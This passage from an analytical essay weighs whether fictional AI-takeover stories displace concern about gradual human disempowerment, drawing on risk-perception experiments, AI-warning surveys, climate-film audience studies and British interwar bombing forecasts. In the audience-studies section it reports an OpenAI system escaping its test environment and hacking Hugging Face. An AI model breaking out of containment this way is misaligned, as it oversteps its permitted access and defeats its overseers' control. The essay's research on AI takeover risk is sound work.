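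Experiments on memory support the same conclusion. People asked to recall many things they do that put their health at risk find it harder than people asked to recall a few, and they then judge their own risk to be lower, even though they listed more reasons to worry. An activist who asks an audience for ten examples of how AI could erode democracy may therefore persuade fewer people than one who asks for two. But the effect disappears when the experimenter gives people another explanation for the difficulty, so it might help to tell an audience that a slow process is hard to picture because it is slow, and that this has no bearing on whether it will happen. No one seems to have tried this with AI.

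It is uncertain how far Sherman's result generalises. A later experiment with 57 adults over 55 and 118 undergraduates used symptoms of heart disease and diabetes that were easy or harder to imagine, followed by a message about exercise. Ease of imagining again mattered, but the experiment did not reproduce earlier findings on how the wording of the message worked. It supports Sherman's result only weakly, because it measured attitudes to exercise rather than the perceived chance of falling ill.

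### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens to possibilities that nobody mentions, whereas the experiments described so far concern events that people thought about. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system might fail. The failure goes at the top, the main causes branch out below it, and each cause divides into more specific ones. Here the failure was a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and one for all other problems.

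Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. Some saw the whole tree. Others saw a version with three branches removed, along with instructions saying that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The percentages here are the average answers from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

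| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
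| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The three branches missing from the middle version accounted for 39 of every 100 failures in the full tree. People who saw the middle version put only about 6 of those 39 into "all other problems" and spread nearly all the rest over the causes they could see. The share of failures attributed to batteries rose from about a quarter to more than two-fifths, although the middle version gave no new information about batteries.

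Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Their estimate for all other problems rose from 6% to 21.5% when it should have reached 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the needed increase and the ordinary group only 16%, but the comparison includes just 29 mechanics.

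A similar tree for AI catastrophe might have branches for a robot revolt, terrorists and an arms race. Gradual disempowerment would fall under "all other problems", and people would probably give that branch far too little probability. Specialists might do better than the public but still not well. Slovic and colleagues list slowness to detect chronic, cumulative effects among the ways experts overlook paths to disaster. For example, people had long counted mining accidents as a harm from burning coal but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.

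The table is limited as evidence for displacement because the answers had to add up to 100, so any increase for batteries had to come from somewhere else. Fischhoff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study by also asking how likely a starting failure was at all. People who saw the pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail than people who saw the full one did. Leaving out a danger can therefore lower total concern as well as distort how people divide it.

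The study also found that adding detail to a branch made little difference. Merely mentioning the branch was enough for people to estimate how troublesome it would look when fully described. So people who are already filling in a list of dangers may not need a film like *Terminator* to consider gradual disempowerment, as long as it is on the list. But the same set of problems seemed to account for about 30% more failures when the experimenters presented it as two branches instead of one. A list that separates rogue military AI from rogue household robots, but puts everything slow under "social effects", would therefore tilt estimates toward rogue machines.

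Psychologists have disagreed about why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that the missing causes don't come to mind. Ambiguity means that people think of them but file them under a branch they can see, for instance by counting an ignition fault as an engine problem. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. The distinction matters for AI because some people who give the slow danger no points may have counted it under unemployment rather than overlooked it.

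### Details that make a forecast seem likelier

A story's details can't make it more probable, because the probability of two things both happening cannot exceed the probability of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain an AI takeover, and 10 of those 50 takeovers begin as in the film, when a military AI resists being switched off. The probability of a takeover is then 5%, and the probability of a film-style takeover is 1%. Someone who gave a film-style takeover 3% and a takeover of any kind 2% would be contradicting himself, because every film-style takeover is also a takeover.

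Tversky and Kahneman showed that people do contradict themselves in this way. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates about events that might happen in North America the following year. One half estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the one with the earthquake. (These are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very large guesses.)

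The same thing happened in Istanbul that July with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The suspension must be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together, so at least one of the figures was badly wrong. Even if relations could break down only over Poland, the two chances would be equal, but the second estimate was more than three times the first.

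Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Asked whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of 142 undergraduates chose the feminist bank teller. Critics argue that people naturally take "bank teller" in such questions to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like plausible. This may explain some of the Linda result, although Tversky and Kahneman tested several rewordings and the error persisted in most of them. It doesn't explain the forecasts because, as Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group in Istanbul saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

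An added detail makes an event seem likelier only if the two are connected. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man was likelier to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate halved to 29%. A motive can also make an event seem likelier. Students thought it likelier that a businessman under police investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not the first thing people would think of. Skynet's motive in *Terminator 2*, self-defence, seems to meet these conditions. Gradual disempowerment needs no motive, but it has plenty of causal links that a good writer could use to make it seem likely, perhaps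 likelier than it is.

Tversky and Kahneman have nothing against scenarios as such. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. They object to using them as the main way of judging probability, partly because of the error about details and partly because a scenario follows a single path. An outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, then seems likelier than an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it succeeds only about 35% of the time, yet no single way of failing looks very threatening. A slow loss of influence could also happen by many routes, through wages, elections or the army, and none of them may seem likely enough to worry about. (The comparison is only partly fair, since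 Kulveit and colleagues expect the routes to reinforce one another.)

People make fewer of these errors when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had heart attacks, and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. The share was 25% when students were asked how many men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster who has just read a gripping scenario can use the same method by estimating how many of 100 possible futures contain a takeover of any kind, and how many of those look like the one in the scenario.

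### Dread and dull causes of death

The most direct evidence on neglected slow dangers comes from people's estimates of how others die. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and exaggerate some causes relative to others that are equally frequent. According to Slovic and colleagues, students and members of the League of Women Voters thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. Homicide killed around 18,900 people a year and diabetes almost 39,000, but the average estimates were about 5,600 and 1,500. The causes that people exaggerated were dramatic, like tornadoes and murder. Those they underrated, like diabetes, asthma and stroke, kill one person at a time and are common in nonfatal form.

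Newspapers had similar biases. Two papers on opposite coasts of the United States printed about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers tended to judge the causes of death that the papers reported more often to be more frequent (a correlation of about 0.70), and the relationship was even closer once the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths. The coverage may have shaped readers' beliefs, but Slovic and colleagues warn that the influence might run in the other direction, with editors printing what readers already find important. Studios may likewise keep making films about robot revolts because audiences already find the subject important.

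Dread makes people react more strongly to some dangers than to others that are just as deadly. In the late 1970s, nuclear power aroused more dread than almost any other technology. Medical X-rays carry similar radiation risks, but people did not dread them in the same way and often underestimated those risks. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the association with nuclear weapons makes power stations seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Other qualities also affect how people feel about a hazard, they say, including whether it is voluntary, familiar and immediate, and whether it threatens future generations.

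A robot revolt has nearly every quality that makes a danger dreadful. Gradual disempowerment has some of them, since it would threaten future generations and might be impossible to control, but it arrives through familiar products that people choose to buy. Comparing nuclear power with X-rays can't show which quality matters most, because it can't separate the effect of many people dying at once from the effects of novelty and the memory of Hiroshima.

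Fear of one danger can also spread to others, which helps those who defend takeover stories. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, researchers exposed people in public places to someone sneezing and then asked them about various risks. These people gave higher estimates than others did of the chance of catching a serious disease, but also of having a heart attack and of dying from a crime or an accident. This is a small example of growth in concern. In a second experiment, the sneeze made people more inclined to favour federal spending on flu vaccines over spending on green jobs, which is an example of displacement. A single cue may therefore make people more anxious about dangers in general while shifting their spending preferences towards the one they were reminded of. However, psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments in which a small passing cue changes unrelated judgements,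 so these two deserve some caution.

### From judgements to preparations

The conjunction error has the strongest support. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, and found the error among doctors and forecasters as well as students. Their results don't show how common it is outside the laboratory, because they designed the problems to produce it. The fault-tree result also looks solid, since it recurred in a second study and among mechanics, and Russo and Kolzow dispute only its cause. Several teams found that imagining an event makes it seem likelier, but the experiments were often small, and Carroll's football result was mixed. Sherman's finding about events that are hard to picture has the weakest support, though it matters most to the argument about fiction.

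In all of these experiments, people read a few lines, imagined something for a while, and answered almost immediately. Few experimenters checked whether the effect lasted a month, and it may not. Even homeowners who have lived through an earthquake buy far more earthquake insurance at first, then steadily less as their memories fade. Many participants in the experiments were students, who faced no consequences for careless answers. None of the participants watched a two-hour film they knew was fictional, as audiences for disaster films do.

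The experiments are the strongest evidence in the dispute so far for the first of the three links, the claim that stories fix attention on one scenario, but their support is limited. Picturing an event makes it seem more likely, and people overlook causes that nobody mentions. However, concern for other dangers clearly fell only when people had to divide a fixed total or left a danger off the list altogether.

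The evidence for the second link, that attention steers preparedness, comes from studies of cable subscriptions, earthquake insurance and the opinions people gave just after hearing a sneeze. Nobody in these studies set a budget. Officials who do have colleagues, statistics and months to think, all of which might correct a first impression. The experiments don't test the third link, whether preparations for a takeover fit a slow loss of influence, because nobody in them had to prepare for one danger and then face a different one.

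## Studies of audiences for disaster films and AI warnings

Researchers have also given thousands of people warnings about AI and questioned cinemagoers before and after a disaster film. Like the students in the laboratory, these people do not set budgets, but they read and watched material much closer to what the public ordinarily sees than a sentence about a flood in California.

### Headlines about extinction

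Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test so far of displacement, the idea that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does today. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, for three online experiments. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

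Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, chance would produce three or four "significant" results among that many tests at the usual 5% level, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted P-values. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines, with the adjusted P-value in brackets, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

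| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
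| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

After reading about extinction, people rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of present harms mostly did not change, though one rose slightly in February.

The May experiment was the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with displacement. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 just misses the threshold, but it is little different from 0.049. A better reason for doubt is that the same question in the larger June experiment showed a small difference in the opposite direction. Combined, the two estimates suggest a fall of between 0.1 and 0.2 points, depending on how they are weighted, though a true effect of zero wouldn't be surprising.

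If the May result is real, people may have been comparing present harms with human extinction. Biased hiring software looks minor next to extinction, and so would a gradual loss of political influence in a country where everyone is still alive and well fed. People probably weren't forgetting present harms, since the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make those harms look more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That falls short of showing that stories about robot revolts don't distract people.

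Reading five headlines once in a survey differs from watching a film, which has characters and a plot. Even the control group had presumably known about *Terminator* for years, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard many.

The harms differ too. Participants already knew about misinformation and job losses, and whichever headlines they read, they thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing an existential catastrophe. Firmly held worries are hard to displace. Most people have never heard of gradual disempowerment, so a more dramatic threat might more easily keep them from worrying about it.

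The questionnaire also named the harms it covered, so it couldn't detect the neglect of unmentioned causes that Fischhoff and colleagues found. Participants rated each harm separately, so they never had to trade one off against another, as people dividing a research budget do. The ratings may be fairly coarse anyway, since participants expected existential and present harms to have about the same impact. Displacement can also happen without any change in public opinion, for example when two campaign groups compete for the same minister's time.

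### Slow and sudden dangers side by side

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one group watches or reads about a sudden AI takeover, another follows a gradual loss of human influence, and both then say what they fear and what they would pay to prevent it. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, offers the nearest substitute, a ranking of worries. It surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 on how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems with AI.

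Misinformation came first, scams second, and authoritarian surveillance and control third. Job losses and the concentration of power in a few hands, which both play a part in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, came fourth and fifth. Armed drones that choose their own targets, the item most like a film robot, came sixth. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", which is close to gradual disempowerment, came seventh. Superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth. The margins of error overlap for most of the middle ranks, so the gap between seventh and thirteenth is only weak evidence that people fear the slow danger more. But the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public can think only of a robot revolt.

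As with Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire, this result should be read with caution because participants rated a list written for them. Far fewer might have thought of ceding control if they had written down their own fears about AI.

People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This counts against the idea that people divide neatly into those who fear machines and those who fear companies. Defenders of takeover stories might also take it as a sign that worry about AI grows as a whole, but it doesn't rule out one worry displacing another in the same person. Rich people spend more than poor people on both food and holidays, yet someone who spends more on a holiday this year may still have less for food.

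Travis M. also gave a random half of the participants a longer description of each problem, with examples, some of them vivid, such as a billion superintelligent copies working in perfect coordination. Average concern in that group was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. This agrees with what Fischhoff and colleagues found when they added detail to their list of car faults.

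Undramatic worries about AI can spread without a blockbuster. In a survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to make them better. For problem-solving, 38% expected people to get worse and 29% better. These fears are about personal abilities, however, and someone can worry that her children will lose the ability to make friends without wondering who will influence the government.

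### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

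Because participants had to pick a winner and a loser each time, the test shows only relative appeal. A message about extinction might move people and still lose to one about their children. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy groups, offer three explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from general psychology, and the message test can't show which, if any, is correct.

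Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Matrix* and *Terminator* give audiences a familiar picture of losing control to machines, but also leave the impression that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than serious policy. The films may therefore hurt preparation for the disaster they depict, a possibility missing from the argument about displacement. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other writers to support this view and offer no measurements of their own.

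The success of messages about jobs should encourage people worried about gradual disempowerment, since that process begins with lost jobs. But in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If millions of people respond to automation by retraining, they will be adapting to gradual disempowerment without resisting it. A campaign about jobs could also win displaced workers a generous income, which Kulveit and colleagues don't regard as a cure for gradual disempowerment.

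A real incident may change people's views of AI risk more than the wording of a warning does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted, moment by moment, to warnings about AI. In late July 2026, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build AI. Liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Details then emerged of an OpenAI system that had escaped its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident in the August script, and participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched. Most hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

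They also started to mention films and series, among them *Terminator*, *2001*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The August script's references to science fiction and Hollywood may have prompted them. Engagious, a message-testing firm, also changed other lines between the two rounds and did not assign people to scripts at random, so we can't be sure that the incident alone changed their minds. Still, these people had known the films for years without believing in the danger, and they began using them to talk about it after a real event made it believable.

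In July, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This is awkward for both critics and defenders of takeover stories, who assume that people's fears determine what they support. The policies in the recommended script include government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and a stronger say for citizens over data centres. The kill switch is a defence against a takeover, and a say over data centres would preserve a little public influence over AI.

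A longer and blunter warning can also persuade people, at least those who come to hear it. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

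This fits badly with the idea that people shut out blunt reminders of death. But people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unlike members of an online survey panel, and Kestin and Soares admit that an audience may feel pressure to agree with the speaker. Their question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell which of the two people had come to fear. They didn't ask about other dangers, so the survey has no bearing on displacement. Wilson's pilot study, which he described on the Effective Altruism Forum, is weaker evidence still. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, 79% of his participants said that they were more concerned, but people who have just read a warning may feel that the researcher wants this answer.

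### A slow danger filmed as a sudden one

Climate change is probably the best comparison for gradual disempowerment, because film-makers once portrayed that slow danger as a sudden one. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), melting ice shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, and a new ice age arrives almost overnight.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Of the 404 who agreed to take part, 301 completed both questionnaires. Only 5% had come out of an interest in climate or environmental films, and most had come because they liked the trailer, so this audience was less self-selected than the one at Harvard. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% became more concerned and 12% less, while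 most people's answers didn't change.

Concern also rose about two dangers that the film isn't about, biodiversity loss and radioactive waste. Lowe and colleagues found no significant change in concern about AIDS, poverty, terrorism or genetically modified food. Viewers were slightly more worried about the environment in general but no more worried about the world in general, and no less worried about anything on the list. The increase spread only to dangers that people group with climate change. The study had no control group watching a different film, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice in one evening.

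Whether a fictional robot revolt would have the same effect depends on which other dangers its audience associates with it. The correlations that Travis M. found suggest that people lump AI dangers together, so fear of a takeover might lead to fear of ceding control. But someone who thinks of gradual disempowerment as a matter of jobs and taxes might not connect it with killer robots, just as the Norwich audience did not connect climate change with poverty.

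Although viewers' concern rose, their rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Lowe and colleagues summarise this as a reduced belief in extreme events, which goes a little further than the question. Viewers rated the film's own sudden climate change only afterwards, at 4.34, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The researchers' explanation is that viewers took the disaster on screen for science fiction and discounted the real one along with it. One viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". If a film about a robot revolt works in the same way, it could make people more anxious about AI while persuading them that nothing of the kind will happen.

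Lowe and colleagues talked to 11 of the viewers a month later. Several admitted that everyday matters had soon displaced their concern. Most found the film's events unbelievable, and some expected gradual or minor change instead, though gradual change can still be large. Immediately after the film, nearly 44% of the audience had said they would do more about climate change. Those who had done so were mostly recycling more, which does fairly little to cut emissions. The film included no advice on what to do, so people turned to the green habit they knew best.

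American results look more favourable to film. Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow* describes his national surveys a week before the release of the film of that name, three weeks after it and four months later. Of those who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to expect more intense weather, to support climate policy and to say they would change their behaviour. These differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors, but people chose whether to see the film, and those who did may already have been more worried for reasons he didn't control for.

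The film's effect on the country seems to have been modest, although Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a large-scale social impact. By his figures, about a tenth of Americans saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised concern across the country by only about one percentage point. Attention was also brief. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that visits to six websites about global warming were higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it.

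The film had a clearer influence on what people expected to happen. Leiserowitz writes that many Americans had thought of climate change as a slow, incremental process. The research grant's summary, on the grants database Grantome, predicted that the film would shift this picture towards abrupt and catastrophic change. Afterwards, viewers were more likely than others to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age, the film's two premises. Adults add "facts" from fiction to their general knowledge even when they are false, according to *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a paper on the psychology of horror films.

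This is the best evidence so far that a story can focus attention on one scenario, in this case a sudden version of a slow danger. That focus may have done no harm, because cutting emissions is the remedy for both gradual warming and a collapsing ocean current. Viewers who feared the wrong version could still support the right policy. But sudden and slow AI disasters need partly different remedies, so a viewer who feared the wrong one might support a kill switch and oppose a tax reform.

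The British and American results conflict on whether the film made climate change seem more likely. Part of the reason may be that Lowe and colleagues asked about people's own lifetimes, while Leiserowitz asked about the weather over the next 50 years. The setting may also have mattered, since some Norwich viewers felt remote from a disaster in New York. The methods differed too. Lowe and colleagues followed the same people through one evening, whereas Leiserowitz compared different people weeks later, when viewers could have forgotten the film's absurdities but remembered its images. Both found more concern among people who had seen the film, and Hoes and Gilardi found a similar increase with headlines about extinction. Neither Lowe and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi found a reliable fall in concern about anything else.

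Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* (1983), an American television film about nuclear war, among the films that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public, though they give no figures. They argue that it succeeded where warnings of extinction by AI fail because nuclear war was not remote in 1983. Two cities had already suffered nuclear attack, and many millions of people remembered the firebombing of others.

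If they are right, a story draws much of its force from what its audience has already lived through. Stories about an AI takeover had little such experience to draw on before incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. Stories about gradual disempowerment may have more than it seems, because many people have watched a town lose its main employer and then its influence. A writer could start with such a town. The comparison would be imperfect, since its people could still vote, strike or move elsewhere, but it would be more familiar to most audiences than a rogue military computer.

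### Horror fans and zombies

Transfer is harder to study than concern, because researchers need people who have rehearsed one disaster and then gone through another. Covid-19 made this possible. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* reports a finding by Scrivner and colleagues (2021) that people who had seen more horror films described themselves as more psychologically resilient during the early months of the pandemic. One possible reason is that horror fans had practised managing fear, even though the films were about something else.

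The study can't show that the films caused the resilience, because people who are already resilient may be more likely to enjoy horror. Real events also influence which films people watch. Demand for *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, rose sharply in 2020 because people were already living through a pandemic. Resilience is also only a small part of preparedness, since a person who gets through a lockdown without despair still needs masks and a working hospital. In a gradual disaster, staying calm might even be a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will fail to object in time, and someone who copes well with each small loss has less reason to object.

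Public health officials have argued more deliberately that preparing for a fictional disaster helps people prepare for real ones. On 16 May 2011, Ali Khan of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published "Preparedness 101: Zombie Apocalypse" on the agency's website. Calisher (2021) explains in *We can reject a zombie apocalypse* that Khan used zombies to attract mainly younger readers to a post about natural disasters and epidemics. The post told readers to store a gallon of water per person per day, food that keeps, and their medicines. *Microbial pathogens in the movies*, an article on films about infection, gives the campaign's apparent motto, that anybody prepared for zombies is also prepared for a tornado or an earthquake.

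Calisher thinks the post succeeded in attracting readers and dismisses the few critics who complained about the use of public money. But it is easier to attract readers than to get them to prepare, and someone who enjoys a joke about zombies may never store any water. Testing whether the campaign worked would require comparing the emergency supplies of people who read the post with those of people who didn't.

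The reasoning behind the campaign is still sound, because almost any disaster that cuts off access to shops and running water calls for the same supplies. The campaign also didn't depend on anyone believing in zombies, since Khan took advice he had selected for real disasters and attached it to one everyone knew was imaginary. A film about a robot revolt comes without such advice, so viewers who want to prepare have to work out for themselves what would help.

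For AI, the nearest equivalent of stored water might be the ability to keep hospitals, courts and payrolls running when AI systems are switched off. That would help during a takeover and slow the drift into dependence, as long as people kept practising the skills. But a household can't build this ability alone. Hospitals and governments would have to keep paying for staff they rarely seemed to need, even while their competitors or neighbours saved the money.

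## Governments that acted on a story

Presidents and ministers watch films too, and they can act on them by signing directives and ordering supplies. Journalists and historians have traced decisions by Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and the British health secretary Matt Hancock to a film or a novel. In Britain between the world wars, novelists, film-makers and official forecasters described the next war in much the same way, and the government spent years preparing for the war they described.

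### Waiting for the bomber

In *Things to Come* (1936), a film that H. G. Wells adapted from his book, aircraft attack a city called Everytown with explosives and gas, and the war that follows ruins civilisation. Many British people expected something similar. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, writes that books, the press, the cinema, radio and the theatre helped shape public opinion about the coming war. People feared what Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) calls the "knock-out blow", in which bombers would kill huge numbers within days, the survivors would panic, and the government would have to surrender. Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and two years later Winston Churchill predicted that at least 3 or 4 million people would flee London for the open country.

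Official forecasts were just as frightening, largely because they assumed 50 casualties per ton of bombs. Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Consequences* traces this figure to 16 German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff, who did the Royal Air Force's planning, estimated that 21 tons of bombs had killed or injured 1,088 people, or 52 per ton, and rounded this to 50. But the 1,088 included 130 people hit by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells and 28 caught in a rush for a shelter. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure came from, but they still used it. The Air Staff also kept raising its estimate of the bombs that Germany might drop, from 100 tons on the first day in 1924 to as many as 3,500 in 1937. Multiplying tons by casualties per ton, planners arrived at 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in 60 days.

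Later the Home Office's air-raid department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton, after reports of raids on Barcelona in March 1938. Fuller figures for Barcelona arrived about six months later and showed only 17 per ton, close to what British cities later suffered. Titmuss could not establish whether everyone who needed these figures saw them.

The British government planned for mass death and panic. The Home Office considered burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied 3 to 4 million cases of panic and hysteria within six months. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds leaving the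 city. The Ministry asked the India Office to suggest someone with experience of managing large crowds, and a retired police chief joined one of its committees.

Another of Titmuss's chapters, *Arithmetic of Stress*, compares many of these forecasts with what happened.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
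| Killed and injured per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 222,000 in the whole war |
| Homeless people needing an official billet | A "small residuum" | Over 366,000 in the London region in nine months |

The expected panic did not happen either. Psychiatrists' consulting rooms were empty, as The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss's book, and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities.

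Bombs turned out to be much worse at killing people than the forecasters had thought, and better at wrecking houses. A ton of high explosive on a large city killed four or five people and drove about 115 from their homes, 35 of them permanently. By the end of June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes for anything from a day to more than a month, according to Titmuss's chapter *The Challenge of London's Homeless*. (He counts some of them more than once.)

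Officials had received several hints that bombing would leave many people alive but homeless. A 1936 report described what a 500-pound bomb would do to a street of middle-class houses. It would bring down three or four on each side and damage about a hundred more, but residents sheltering below ground might well survive. This was very close to what happened in 1940. Titmuss's chapter *Preparations* explains that the report was circulating two years before the Ministry of Health's poor law division, which dealt with paupers, took charge of the homeless, but the Ministry missed its importance. In 1937 the chairman of another committee warned of "the neglected problem of homeless persons", but ministers did not respond. The committee on compensation expected bombs to destroy half a million houses in a year. At three people to a house, that would have made 1.5 million people homeless, yet the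 estimate doesn't seem to have influenced the officials planning for the homeless.

Those officials first met in February 1939 and worried mainly about a mass flight from London and a breakdown of public order. They proposed feeding stations without seats and temporary shelters without beds because they assumed people would soon move on to friends, neighbours or the countryside. When the London County Council asked to buy blankets that July, officials refused because blankets might tempt people to stay.

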